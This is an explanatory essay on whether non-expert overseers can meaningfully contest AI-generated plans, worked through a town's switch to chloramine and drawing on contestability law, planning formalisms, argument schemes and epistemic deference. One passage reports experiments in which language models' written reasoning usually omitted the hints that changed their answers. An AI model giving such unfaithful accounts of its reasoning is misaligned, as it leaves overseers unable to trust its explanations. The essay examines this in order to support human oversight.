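# Whether non-expert humans can meaningfully contest an AI system's plans

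## What it means to contest a plan

In artificial intelligence, a plan is an ordered set of actions proposed to reach a goal. Specialised software has produced plans for decades, for tasks such as scheduling and routing, and large language models now write them in ordinary prose on almost any subject. Often a person, called the overseer, must approve, reject or change the plan before anyone acts on it. An overseer is a non-expert if they lack the domain knowledge needed to make the plan or to check it fully. A non-expert's approval works as a safeguard only if their objections relate to the plan's real faults. Research on when that happens comes from automated planning, from work on explaining AI decisions, and from experiments in which people judge the arguments of AI systems. Most of those experiments test answers to factual questions, so they provide only indirect evidence about plans.

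Suppose a town disinfects its drinking water with chlorine and wants to change to chloramine, a compound of chlorine and ammonia that lasts longer in the pipes. An AI system draws up a two-step plan to install equipment that feeds ammonia into the water and then switch the disinfectant. A council member with no training in chemistry has to decide whether to approve it.

Suppose first that the plan schedules the switch for March and the installation of the ammonia feed for May. The planning system's own description of the switch lists a working feed as a requirement, so anyone who compares the two dates can see that March is too early. An inconsistency is a fault like this one, which a reader can find using only the plan and the information behind it.

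Suppose the dates are right, but the plan doesn't account for a dialysis clinic on the edge of town. Chloramine is safe to drink at the usual dose, but it damages red blood cells if it enters the bloodstream, and dialysis brings large volumes of water into close contact with the patient's blood. The clinic needs a warning and probably different filters. The AI system had no record of the clinic, but the council member drives past it every week. This is a fillable gap, meaning that the plan lacks a fact the overseer happens to know.

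In the last case, which is worse, the town has old lead pipes, and the new chemistry dissolves the mineral crust inside them and releases lead into the water, as happened in Washington, D.C. The AI system has no information about this reaction, and the council member has never heard of it. The reaction is a shared omission, meaning a fact that matters to the plan but that neither of them has considered.

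The domain model separates the three cases. It is the description of the world that a planner works from, including what each action requires and what it changes. In older planning software, it is a file that an engineer writes and anyone can open. When a language model produces the plan, the domain model may not be written down, and the overseer has to guess at it from the text. Planning researchers usually define a correct plan relative to the domain model. *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025), a study of how people's trust responds to plans from two kinds of planner, counts a plan as incorrect if it violates a precondition of some action (something that must hold before the action can work) or fails to reach the goal. The March plan is incorrect by that test. The plan that overlooks the clinic and the plan that releases lead both pass, because the domain model contains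 neither a clinic nor any lead.

Whether a missing fact is a fillable gap or a shared omission depends on the overseer. The lead problem would be a fillable gap if the council included a retired water chemist, while a member who had just moved to the town might not know about the clinic. Expertise is also relative. A dialysis nurse is not an expert on water treatment as a whole but knows more than most engineers about one of its consequences.

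### Contesting, asking, vetoing and editing

Contesting a plan means objecting to it on stated grounds, in a process that can change the plan. Several other things an overseer might do look similar.

If the council member asks why the town should switch at all, she has not yet objected to anything, though the answer may give her something to object to. She can understand the plan well enough to explain to a neighbour why utilities favour chloramine and still have no complaint. She can also raise a concern about the clinic while understanding almost none of the chemistry. The people interviewed for *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025), a study of explainability and contestability in public-sector AI, made a similar distinction. They connected explainability with knowing how a system works and who is responsible for it, and contestability with being able to "push back" and file complaints.

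A veto stops the plan without showing the planner what to fix. If the council member votes no without a reason, the next draft may well overlook the clinic again. Editing lets her change the plan without anyone having to ask whether the change is sound. If she moved the switch from April to January to fit the budget year, she might schedule it before the feed is installed, creating the kind of inconsistency she should have caught. Giving grounds for an objection is useful because someone else can test them before the plan changes.

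Most writing on contestability concerns decisions that a system has already made about one person, such as refusing a loan. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, define contestability as giving that person enough information to demand that the decision be revoked. They separate it from recourse, which is advice on how to get a better decision next time, such as telling a job applicant that one more internship would have led to an interview. According to Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, recourse helps the person adapt to a decision that is presumed right, whereas contestability starts from the possibility that the decision is wrong. A utility that advises households to buy filters is offering something like recourse, while a household that wants the switch postponed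 until someone has tested the pipes is contesting the plan.

The definitions also apply to plans, except that the objection comes before the action. For Huang and Grote, the purpose of contestability is to alter a past decision, whereas the council member objects before anyone has touched the water supply. A good objection at that stage prevents harm that a later one could only stop. But she also has less information. A refused applicant knows the outcome and their own finances, while she has only a forecast about pipes she has never seen.

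European law treats people affected by a decision separately from people who oversee the system. Article 22(3) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people affected by certain automated decisions the right to obtain human intervention, to express their view and "to contest the decision" (quoted in Hirsbrunner, Kleemann and Tahraoui, 2025, *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice*). Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers the people assigned to oversee high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must supply such a system in a form that lets overseers understand its limits, interpret its output, and disregard, override or stop it. Under the amending regulation on EUR-Lex, these requirements apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by the product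 legislation in Annex I. The council member resembles an Article 14 overseer because her task is to judge a plan for the whole town, whether or not it affects her.

### What a process of contestation needs

*Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the most useful general scheme, which has four parts. The system must explain what it did. The person contesting must give grounds, meaning reasons or evidence against it. The two must be able to respond to each other, in conversation or in a more structured format. Finally, if an objection succeeds, the system must be capable of redress, which means revising how it makes decisions. This is a position paper with no experiments. Its larger proposal is to build such systems on computational argumentation, a family of methods that represent information as arguments that attack or support one another,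 but the four parts make sense without that proposal.

Leofante and colleagues also distinguish three targets of contestation: a model's output, its reasoning in a particular case, and the model as a whole. In their example, a bank's model counts applicants as continuously employed if they have a job and have taken no career breaks, gives loans to those applicants, and refuses everyone else. An applicant whose career breaks were parental leave can contest the refusal without knowing how the model reached it. She can also contest the reasoning by arguing that parental leave should not count against continuous employment. A regulator can contest the whole model on the ground that its definition of continuous employment is too strict for applicants in general. Redress might mean rewriting the definition to allow for parental leave. People can contest an output without an explanation, although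 a good explanation makes for a better objection. They need an explanation to contest the reasoning or the model, since otherwise they would have nothing to examine.

For a plan, the output is the list of actions and dates. The reasoning is how the planner got from its domain model to that list, and the domain model is the main part of the "whole model" that an overseer might challenge. The council member contests the output when she says that the town cannot switch in March. If she asks why the planner chose March and finds that it assumed the feed was already in place, she can contest the reasoning as well. When she brings up the clinic, she is contesting the domain model, so redress has to include correcting the planner's description of the town. If the planner only adds a letter to the clinic to this plan, it may repeat the mistake in the next one.

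Leofante and colleagues set aside objections to the inputs of a decision, because correcting an input does not require any change to the model. That is reasonable for loans, but with plans the boundary is hard to draw. Whether the clinic is a missing input or a missing piece of the domain model is largely a matter of bookkeeping, and local facts of this kind are what a non-expert is most likely to have. Freiesleben and colleagues give them a central place. They name three sorts of evidence that should lead a decision maker to reverse a decision by its own standards:

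- incorrect information about the person, which would have led to a different decision if corrected
- evidence that the decision maker neglected and that would overturn the decision
- conflicting predictions from several models that have equally good support

The clinic is a case of neglected evidence. A layperson can also contest a plan because it conflicts with another plan, as with conflicting predictions, and needs little expertise to do so. If a second planner with an equally good record recommended months of corrosion tests before any switch, the council member could object because the planners disagreed, without being able to say which one was right.

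An explanation alone does not always give a person sufficient grounds to contest a decision, even if it helps her notice a clash with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues take the example of a loan model in which asking for more money raises the applicant's chance of approval, which is probably a mistake. They show that even when the applicant's intuition is correct, the clash establishes only that the model errs somewhere among cases similar to hers. It does not establish that the model erred in her case, so the bank has no sufficient reason to reverse its decision. Their argument concerns models that sort people into two groups, and it may not hold unchanged for plans. The difficulty is simpler in the case of the lead pipes, where an explanation that reproduced the planner's reasoning perfectly would not mention lead, because lead played no part in the reasoning. The council member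 could follow every step and still have no grounds to offer.

How much she can do in that position depends partly on who has the burden of proof. Huang and Grote place the burden in contesting on the affected person, who has to detect the error, while developers and the authorities that use the model have to show that it is reliable in general. Hirsbrunner and colleagues, writing about automated decisions, say the operator should have to demonstrate that the decision is fair and complies with the relevant norms. The council member cannot detect the lead problem, so she could not raise it if the burden were hers. If it were the operator's, she could object that nobody has shown what the new water will do to the pipes, and the utility would have to find out. But she could make the same kind of objection to any plan, including a good one.

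People who imagine contesting an algorithmic decision tend to want help. In *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes and asked them to imagine that an Amsterdam risk-scoring system had flagged them for illegal holiday letting. The participants wanted to make sense of the information together with officials and outside parties, to have support in making their case, and to know who was responsible for what. The interviews recorded what people said they needed, but did not test whether such help would make them better at telling a wrong decision from a right one.

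### When contesting is meaningful

An overseer can have all of this, including an explanation and a channel for objections, and still contribute nothing. For contesting to be meaningful, overseers must also object more often to faulty plans than to sound ones, and their good objections must change the plan.

To illustrate the first condition, suppose an AI system proposes 100 plans, of which 10 are faulty. If the overseer accepts every plan, 10% of the approved plans are faulty. The result of accepting everything is the deference baseline, and human oversight adds something only if it improves on that baseline.

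A selective overseer objects to 6 of the 10 faulty plans and 18 of the 90 sound ones. If each objection blocks a plan, 76 plans go ahead, of which 4 (5.3%) are faulty. She has roughly halved the share of faulty plans, but she has also blocked 18 sound ones. A second overseer objects to 20% of each kind, or 2 faulty plans and 18 sound ones. He approves 80 plans, of which 8 (10%) are faulty. He has blocked a fifth of the town's plans, and those he approved are no safer on average than if he had approved all 100.

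An overseer can also do worse than simply deferring to the AI. If the faulty plans come with more persuasive explanations, the overseer might object to only 1 of the 10 faulty plans but to 27 of the 90 sound ones, which would raise the share of faulty plans among those approved from 10% to 12.5%.

| Overseer | Objections to the 10 faulty plans | Objections to the 90 sound plans | Plans approved | Faulty among approved | Correct verdicts out of 100 |
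|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 100 | 10 (10%) | 90 |
| Selective | 6 | 18 | 76 | 4 (5.3%) | 78 |
| Indiscriminate | 2 | 18 | 80 | 8 (10%) | 74 |
| Misled | 1 | 27 | 72 | 9 (12.5%) | 64 |

The general rule is short. Let *p* be the share of proposed plans that are faulty, *h* the share of faulty plans to which the overseer objects, and *f* the share of sound plans to which she objects. The share of faulty plans among those she approves is then

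*p*(1 − *h*) / [*p*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

and, as long as some plans are faulty and some sound, this is lower than *p* exactly when *h* is greater than *f*. The number of objections an overseer makes therefore reveals very little. Both the selective overseer and the indiscriminate one object often, and only the first does any good.

The last column of the table, which counts correct verdicts, can mislead. The selective overseer gets 78 plans out of 100 right, while the one who accepts everything gets 90. But counting correct verdicts gives a needless objection the same weight as a missed fault, and for drinking water a missed fault is clearly worse. The selective overseer's objections keep 6 faulty plans from going ahead and needlessly hold up 18 sound ones, so they are worth making if a fault that goes through does more than three times as much harm as a needless objection. Experiments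 that report only how often people reach the right answer leave out this trade-off. A person can score below the deference baseline in accuracy and still make the set of approved plans safer.

The trade-off also gets worse as the AI system improves. If only 10 of 1,000 plans are faulty and the overseer is as discerning as before, she still catches 6 of the 10. But she also objects to 198 sound plans, which is 33 needless objections for every useful one, up from 3. After a hundred needless objections, her colleagues may reasonably stop listening before she brings up the clinic.

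If they do stop listening, the second condition fails. So far the arithmetic has assumed that an objection stops a plan. Suppose instead that it leads to a review. If the reviewers repair all 6 faulty plans that the selective overseer picked out of the original 100 and dismiss her 18 needless objections, all 100 plans go ahead and 4 are faulty. If they repair only 3 and let the others through, 7 are faulty. If they repair none, 10 are faulty, the same as the deference baseline, however discerning she was. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) warns that organisations can win deference by displaying procedures that change little in practice. Its remedies include reviewers with guaranteed access to the information they need, a duty to respond to substantial points, and a public register of appeals and their outcomes.

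Changing a plan does not always improve it, either. The language-model planner in *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* could revise a plan in response to a user's feedback, but the revised plan was not guaranteed to be correct. If the council member's objection about the clinic leads to a new draft, she will have to read it as carefully as she read the first.

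## The causal claims in a plan and the questions that test them

Every action in a plan depends on a causal claim, which says what effect the action will have and under what conditions. The water plan depends on the claim that switching the disinfectant will put chloramine in the town's pipes if the ammonia feed works. The council member can check some of the plan's claims by reading, but others would take years of training or a laboratory to check. The two kinds are easier to tell apart when the plan is written in the form that planning software uses.

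### Causal links and threats

In that form, each action has a list of preconditions and a list of effects. To work out what an action does, the software takes the facts that hold beforehand, removes those that the action makes false and adds those that it makes true. Mahesar and Parsons (2021), in *Argument Schemes and Dialogue for Explainable Planning*, give the standard rule, which applies only when all the preconditions hold:

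new state = (*S* \ *post*⁻) ∪ *post*⁺

Here *S* is the set of facts before the action, *post*⁻ is the set of facts the action makes false, and *post*⁺ is the set it makes true. Every other fact carries over unchanged, so the rule contains a second, unstated claim that the action affects nothing else in the model.

The textbook section *Partial-Order Planning* adds two artificial actions to every plan. "Start" supplies the facts that are true at the outset, and "finish" has the goal as its precondition. A simplified water plan then looks like this:

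| Action | What must hold first | What it makes true | What it makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | nothing | the town uses chlorine | nothing |
| Install the ammonia feed | nothing | the feed works | nothing |
| Switch the disinfectant | the town uses chlorine; the feed works | the town uses chloramine | the town uses chlorine |
| Finish | the town uses chloramine | nothing | nothing |

A causal link joins an action that supplies a fact to a later action that needs it. The important link here is ⟨install the feed, the feed works, switch the disinfectant⟩. Links also show why each action is in the plan, since in this kind of planning every action between start and finish has to supply something that another action needs. If the council member found an action that supplied nothing, she could reasonably ask why the town was paying for it.

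To find the inconsistency in the March plan, a program begins with the one fact given at the start, that the town uses chlorine, and checks the actions in date order. The switch comes first, in March. Its first precondition, that the town uses chlorine, holds. Its second, a working feed, doesn't, because the only action that supplies one comes in May, so the program rejects the plan. *Basic POCL Planning Algorithm* (Younes, 2003) uses the term "open condition" for a precondition that the planner has not yet linked to the effect of any action. With these dates, the working feed has to remain an open condition.

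A threat is harder to see. Suppose the utility installs the feed in January and makes the switch in March, but an electrical upgrade in February shuts the feed off. Installation still comes before the switch, but the feed that the switch needs is no longer running. Software finds threats by checking each causal link for a third action that could fall between its two ends and make the linked fact false. As Younes explains, the planner can then move that action before the link begins or after it ends.

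By that rule the upgrade could go before the installation or after the switch. But after the switch, the town would be relying on chloramine with no ammonia going into the water during the upgrade. The program allows this order because the goal in the table is only that the town uses chloramine. If the goal also included "the feed works", a second link would run from the installation to finish, and the upgrade would have to come before the installation. A layperson could find this fault by asking where the ammonia would come from during the upgrade, without knowing what a causal link is.

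The links also show which edits are safe. A partial-order planner orders two actions only when it has to, and any complete order that respects those constraints will reach the goal. If the plan included a leaflet for households that no other step relied on, the council member could move it to suit the budget year, but she couldn't move the switch ahead of the feed.

### From a working plan to a good one

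These checks take every row of the table as true, and they can't establish whether the town should want chloramine at all. To examine that question, argumentation researchers use *argument schemes*, common patterns of reasoning that each come with a set of critical questions. In the philosopher Douglas Walton's scheme for practical reasoning, someone who has a goal ought to take an action that is sufficient to achieve it.

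The conclusion of a practical argument is only a presumption. *Computational Representation of Practical Argument* (Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney, 2006) gives the example of a traveller who has to be in London at 4.15, knows that the 2.30 train will get him there on time, and concludes that he will catch it. He could accept both premises and still not go, because there may be another way to get there, the journey may rule out something better, or it may have other consequences that are bad enough to put him off. Three of Walton's four critical questions cover these objections, and the other asks whether the action is possible. According to Bench-Capon and Atkinson in *Argumentation Schemes*, anyone who relies on such an argument must be prepared, when challenged, to justify it further or withdraw it. A non-expert can therefore put a planner under this obligation without first proving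 that anything is wrong.

Atkinson and colleagues found Walton's "goal" ambiguous. The traveller might want to be in London, to see a friend who is about to emigrate, or to keep up the friendship, and the alternatives differ in each case. If he only wants to keep up the friendship, a telephone call might do. Their revised scheme therefore has five parts: in the present circumstances, take an action, to reach new circumstances, which achieve a goal, which promotes a value. For the water plan, the argument might run as follows:

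- chlorine fades before it reaches the edge of town (circumstances)
- so the town should switch to chloramine (action)
- so that the disinfectant lasts longer in the pipes (new circumstances)
- which will give every tap safe water (goal)
- and protect public health (value)

Someone can question each part, each connection between parts, and whether there is an alternative. Atkinson and colleagues worked through these systematically and arrived at sixteen critical questions. Several concern values, which they think people can rationally disagree about even when they agree on the facts. *States, goals and values* (Atkinson and Bench-Capon, 2016) later extended the approach to record disagreements about what counts as achieving a goal. For example, the utility might consider the water safe if it passes at the official sampling points, while a resident might want a test at the last house on the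 line.

### Questions designed for AI plans

The sixteen questions apply to any proposal for action. Mahesar and Parsons devised a narrower set for plans written in PDDL, the most widely used language for planning software, with four schemes from which a planner can build explanations:

- An action is possible because its preconditions hold in the current state.
- A state comes about because an action has certain effects.
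- An action achieves a goal because the goal holds in the state that follows.
- The whole plan is a solution because each action leads to the next state, and all the goals hold in the last one.

Each scheme is used to answer one critical question. The overseer can ask whether the plan can be a solution, an action can be carried out, a state can come about, or a goal can be achieved. If the council member asks whether the switch can be carried out in March, the planner has to show that the feed works by then, which it can't do. Mahesar and Parsons also build a dialogue system on these questions.

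In an earlier version, *Argument Schemes for Explainable Planning* (2020), Mahesar and Parsons set a higher standard for the first scheme. The planner had to show that the action achieved a goal, and the conclusion was that someone *should* carry it out. The 2021 scheme concludes only that someone *can*. The earlier version seems awkward for steps that only prepare for others, such as installing the feed, which achieves nothing the town wants for its own sake. The later version fits such steps but no longer gives a reason for taking them. A causal link gives the reason the utility installs the feed, which is that the switch needs it.

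In the 2021 paper, Mahesar and Parsons prove that the argument for a plan survives every objection of these four kinds exactly when the plan is valid. The proof treats each question as an attack on an argument and each successful answer as a counterattack, and counts an argument as acceptable if it can be defended in this way. To conclude that the overseer will also accept a valid plan, Mahesar and Parsons assume that she is rational, which here includes believing only the facts in the planning model. The council member doesn't meet that standard once she remembers the dialysis clinic, because the model omits it. The four questions also give her no way to mention the clinic. They can expose an inconsistency by testing the plan against its domain model, but they don't test whether that model describes the town accurately.

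The next table sorts both sets of questions by what the council member would need to tell a good answer from a bad one. Anyone can ask any of them. In the table, local knowledge includes knowing what residents care about. The sorting is a judgement about this plan, and some questions would fall in different categories for another.

| What she needs | Critical question | Scheme | In the water plan |
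|---|---|---|---|
| The plan's text | Do the steps, in order, form a solution? | AI plans | Do they lead from chlorine to chloramine without a break? |
| The plan's text | Can the action be carried out? | both | Does the feed work by the date of the switch? |
| The plan's text | Can this state come about? | AI plans | Which step leaves the town with a working feed? |
| The plan's text | Do the stated effects achieve the goal? | both | Does the forecast show disinfectant reaching every tap? |
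| The plan's text | Are the circumstances, as described, possible? | practical reasoning | Is the feed listed as both installed and on order? |
| Local knowledge | Are the circumstances really as described? | practical reasoning | Does the water go only to homes and shops? |
| Local knowledge | Does the goal promote the value? | practical reasoning | Do people at the edge of town drink tap water or use wells? |
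| Local knowledge | Is there another way to promote the value? | practical reasoning | Would the money do more for health at the local surgery? |
| Local knowledge | Does a side effect harm another value? | practical reasoning | Will bills rise for people who already struggle to pay? |
| Local knowledge | Does the action promote another value? | practical reasoning | Will the work bring jobs to the town? |
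| Local knowledge | Does it rule out another worthwhile action? | practical reasoning | Will it use up the money for flood defences? |
| Local knowledge | Is the value legitimate? | practical reasoning | Is saving the utility money a proper reason to act? |
| Domain expertise | Will the action have the stated consequences? | practical reasoning | Will chloramine last longer in these pipes? |
| Domain expertise | Is there another way to the same consequences? | practical reasoning | Would a different disinfectant last as long? |
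| Domain expertise | Is there another way to the same goal? | practical reasoning | Would extra chlorine stations do as well? |
| Domain expertise | Does a side effect harm the same value? | practical reasoning | Will the new water release lead? |
| Domain expertise | Are the consequences, as described, possible? | practical reasoning | Can any disinfectant stay as strong as the forecast assumes? |
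| Domain expertise | Can the goal be achieved at all? | practical reasoning | Can the utility protect every tap, even on dead-end pipes? |

All four questions for AI plans are in the group that needs only the text. A layperson can therefore use them without help, but a program can answer them faster and without fatigue. The council member adds most in the middle group, where a program has nothing to check the plan against. The question about lead is in the last group. She could read it off the list and ask the planner, but she couldn't tell whether a confident "no" was right.

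Finding some faults takes knowledge from two groups. The council member knows that the clinic exists but may not know what chloramine does to blood. A water engineer may know that but not know about the clinic. "Does the water go only to homes and shops?" is a useful question because the answer brings the two facts together.

### Plans written in prose

A language model is more likely to write something like "Bring the ammonia feed online, then transition to chloramine in the spring to improve disinfection in outlying areas." The sentence implies an order and one precondition and gives a reason, but it leaves out what "online" involves, which facts about the town the model assumed, and what else the change might affect.

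*Argumentative Dialogue As Basis For Human-AI Collaboration* (Berman, 2024) applies a theory by the philosopher Stephen Toulmin that helps to locate what is missing. Toulmin separated a claim from the data that support it and from the warrant, a general statement that connects the two. In the prose plan, the claim is that the town should switch, and the data might be low chlorine readings in outlying areas. The unstated warrant is that chloramine lasts longer than chlorine in pipes. People often leave out warrants. Berman's example is someone who says that it's cold and asks to close the window, without adding that a closed window keeps a room warmer. The listener fills in the warrant from shared experience. Berman warns against relying on this with an AI system, which may not reason as people do. If the plan is outside the overseer's field, she may also lack the experience needed to fill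 in the warrant.

She can get much of it by asking the same three questions about every step. What has to be true before it starts? What will it change? Which later step relies on it? The answers would fill in a table like the one for the water plan, and she or a program could then look for open conditions and threats. A vague word such as "online" would have to become a definite fact with a date.

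But the model would write the table after the plan. If it adds "staff have had training in handling ammonia" to the preconditions, it may have assumed this all along or made it up when asked. This matters less for checking the plan, because the council member can telephone the utility to find out whether the staff have had the training.

### Claims about the world and accounts of the system

Engineers can use water samples to test whether chloramine lasts longer in pipes, but not whether the system recommended it for that reason. The second claim is about the system, and it could be false even if the chemistry is right. For example, the system might have favoured chloramine because a supplier's brochure was among the documents it read.

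To decide on this plan, the council member mainly needs to know whether its claims about the world are true. An account of the system's reasoning becomes important when she can't check those claims and has to judge how far to trust the system, or when she wants to know whether a fault in this plan will recur in the next one.

Developers can accurately explain some simple models. Berman built a chatbot that guesses from people's taste in music whether they are introverted. In its statistical model, each feature pushes the prediction in a fixed direction, independently of the others. When the chatbot gives a warrant, such as that people who like high-energy music are more often introverted, the warrant accurately reflects what the model learned. A user might still doubt that the warrant is true of people. Berman hopes users will notice and discount such doubtful warrants, though he knew of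 no data showing that arguments of this kind help. For black-box models such as deep neural networks, he argues, popular explanation methods can identify which features mattered most to a prediction but can't supply the warrant.

Large language models can write out reasons for anything, but those reasons don't always match what produced the answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic planted hints in questions for models that write out their reasoning before answering. When a model changed its answer to follow a hint, its written reasoning usually didn't mention the hint. Other experiments that year found written reasoning more informative when the model couldn't do the task without writing out the steps. These tests used models that have since been replaced, and mostly questions with known answers. Making a complicated plan may be hard enough that the written steps reveal a good deal. Still,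 a sentence such as "we rejected extra chlorine stations because of their cost" is weak evidence that the system compared the two options.

### How explanations can change beliefs about causes

People can also make the opposite mistake and take a correct account of a system for a claim about the world. *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions* (Tešić and Hahn, 2022) reports two experiments that tested this, with 364 participants in total. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the system's output. Most predictive systems learn correlations, so a counterfactual explanation can be accurate about the system even when making the change in real life would not affect the real outcome.

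In the first experiment, 93 people considered how to help a friend, Tom, raise his salary. The researchers chose nine factors. Some plausibly affect pay, such as education, some are irrelevant, such as owning an office plant, and some are more likely to result from high pay, such as renting a penthouse. They randomly divided the participants into three groups:

- 30 people heard nothing about AI.
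- 31 learned that an AI system used these factors and predicted a salary below £30,000 for Tom.
- 32 also saw a counterfactual explanation for each factor, for example that the system would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had owned an office plant.

Participants then rated, from 0 to 100, how strongly they expected people with each factor to earn more and how strongly they would recommend that Tom acquire that factor in the hope of a pay rise. Tešić and Hahn treated the second rating as a measure of causal belief.

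People who saw explanations recommended action more strongly than either other group (p < 0.001 for both comparisons). The prediction alone did not significantly change recommendations (p = 0.74). Compared with the prediction alone, the explanations did not significantly change how well people expected the factors to predict salary (p = 0.36). So the explanations seem to have affected beliefs about what causes high pay without making the factors look like better predictors. The groups did not differ significantly on education and employment sector, which people already thought worth changing.

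Tešić and Hahn considered this experiment underpowered and its effect relatively small (η² = 0.03), so they repeated it with 271 people. The explanations again led to stronger recommendations, but this time the prediction alone also made a difference compared with hearing nothing about AI (p = 0.02). Half of the groups also saw a note, which told those who saw explanations that AI systems learn correlations and that the explanations did not show what causes higher salaries. The note weakened their recommendations (p = 0.01) to a level not significantly different from that of people who saw only the prediction.

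These experiments concerned predictions about one person's salary, not plans that someone had to approve, and the researchers made up the factors instead of taking them from a real dataset. With plans, the worry is that an explanation could change the beliefs an overseer would use to find fault with them. Someone who starts out thinking that an office plant can't raise a salary has a sound objection to a plan that involves buying one, but the explanations made people more willing to recommend such things. Similarly, if the council member read that the planner would have forecast safer water had the town used chloramine, she might take this as evidence that chloramine makes water safer, when it describes only the forecast.

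A planner could note whether each causal claim rests on an experiment, an established mechanism or a correlation, but none of these experiments tested such notes on plans. The warning about salaries may have worked partly because people had their own ideas about office plants to fall back on. Tešić and Hahn expect explanations to have at least as strong an effect when the topic is unfamiliar, but they did not test this. A council member who learned that the case for chloramine rested on a correlation would know to trust it less, but she would still have no view of her own about the pipes.

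## What a person without domain expertise can judge

A council member with no view of her own about the pipes may seem to have nothing to add to a decision about them. The argument for that conclusion is short:

1. To contest a causal claim, a person has to assess the evidence for it.
2. Assessing the evidence takes expertise in the subject.
3. A non-expert doesn't have that expertise.
4. So a non-expert can only defer to the planner or refuse without good grounds.

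*Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) describes a layman who hasn't carried out the inquiry behind a claim, isn't competent to do so, can't assess its merits and may not understand it. Hardwig thinks the layman can still rationally believe the claim if he has good reasons to think that the expert has good reasons for it. In Hardwig's view, though, he can't rationally rely on his own judgment against someone he accepts as an expert, because he would be replacing an informed opinion with a cruder one.

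Hardwig accepts that a layman may hit on devastating objections. But only someone with the expert's training can tell whether they are devastating, so "rationally he must allow the expert to dispose of them". Suppose the council member brings up the dialysis clinic, and the planner replies that chloramine is safe at the usual dose. Water with that dose is safe to drink but not to use for dialysis, so if she lets the planner dispose of her objection, the plan goes ahead with its fault. Hardwig might answer that a competent water engineer would never have given that reply. If so, his argument supports having a qualified third party, rather than the planner, judge her objection.

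Hardwig defines experts by their sustained inquiry into a subject, and to defer to one, a layman needs good reason to believe that this inquiry took place. An AI planner may not meet this condition. When a language model recommends chloramine over extra chlorine stations, the council member often can't establish that it compared the two. Hardwig also lets a layman refuse to defer if the expert is biased, lying or covering for colleagues. He thinks such complaints matter more coming from a layman than from a fellow expert, who can test the argument itself.

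### Judging the planner instead of the evidence

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, agrees that novices can rarely assess an expert's evidence, but thinks they can sometimes assess the expert. He asks whether a novice who hears two experts disagree can justifiably trust one more than the other while remaining a novice. He considers five sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by other experts, interests and biases, and track records. *Expertise and public policy*, a Parliament of Australia guide for policy makers, recommends a similar list of questions.

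Goldman divides the statements in an expert's argument into esoteric ones, which a novice can't check, and exoteric ones, which she can. "Chloramine won't disturb the crust in old pipes" is esoteric for the council member, but she could check "the town has no lead pipes" if the utility keeps records. She can also watch two experts argue. If one rebuts every point and the other never does, Goldman takes this as a sign, though not proof, that the first knows more. He is warier of quick, smooth answers, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give them too. A language model answers smoothly whether or not it is right, so its fluency is almost no evidence of accuracy. Experiments on AI debate can measure whether the better-defended side is usually right.

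Agreement between experts counts only if they could have disagreed. Goldman shows this with Bayes' rule. Let *H* be the claim, *X* the event that the first expert believes it and *Y* the event that the second does. The strength of their combined support for *H* is

[P(*X* | *H*) / P(*X* | not *H*)] × [P(*Y* | *X* and *H*) / P(*Y* | *X* and not *H*)]

The first fraction measures how strongly one expert's opinion alone supports the claim. If the second expert is just as likely to follow the first when the claim is false as when it is true, the second fraction equals 1 and the extra opinion adds no evidence. Goldman's example is a guru whose disciples believe whatever he believes.

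Suppose the council member thinks the switch is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. A planner approves 90% of safe switches and 30% of unsafe ones, so its approval raises her estimate of the probability that the switch is safe from 50% to 75%. Approval from a second planner with the same record and independent errors would raise it to 90%, but approval from a copy of the first planner that always agrees with it would leave it at 75%.

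Copies of a language model don't always agree, because their answers involve some randomness, but they tend to fail on the same questions. According to *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026), *N* votes with a correlation of *ρ* between each pair are worth about *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*) independent votes. With a correlation of 0.5, ten answers from one model are worth fewer than two independent answers.

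Asking models from different companies may not help a non-expert much. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that AI judges from different providers were about as correlated as those from the same provider. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reported that more accurate models tend to make more correlated errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%.

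None of these studies tested plans. Multiple-choice questions offer only a few wrong answers, so some agreement arises by chance, whereas plans can go wrong in countless ways. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* explains that when errors are spread across many different answers, the most common answer can be right even if most answers are wrong. Agreement between planners might therefore be stronger evidence of a right answer than agreement on a legal quiz. But models trained on much of the same text may leave out the same things, so two plans could agree even though both fail to mention lead. If two copies disagree, the council member still has grounds to object.

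Goldman counts degrees and professional accreditation as appraisals by other experts. The nearest equivalents for an AI planner are test scores and independent audits. A degree in water engineering shows more than the ability to pass the exam, because people who pass can usually do related work. That assumption is riskier for a language model, so the council member should find out what the test contained and who ran it. She could also ask an engineer about the planner. Hardwig is right that consulting experts about experts only extends a layman's dependence, but a day of a corrosion engineer's time may be all the help the town needs.

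Interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The company that supplies an AI planner might likewise have a financial interest in its plans, for example if it also sells ammonia feeds. A bias picked up in training is harder to find, because it can arise without anyone intending it and every copy of the model would have it. The philosopher Guerrero asks what a layperson should do when all the experts may be biased, or when she can't tell which ones are, and suspects that this is the usual situation.

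Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence for judging experts. In 2001, most people had no way to judge a prediction that Santa Fe would see a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to check it. Likewise, a person who can't repair an air conditioner can see that someone else has. An expert who is repeatedly right when many answers are possible is unlikely to be guessing.

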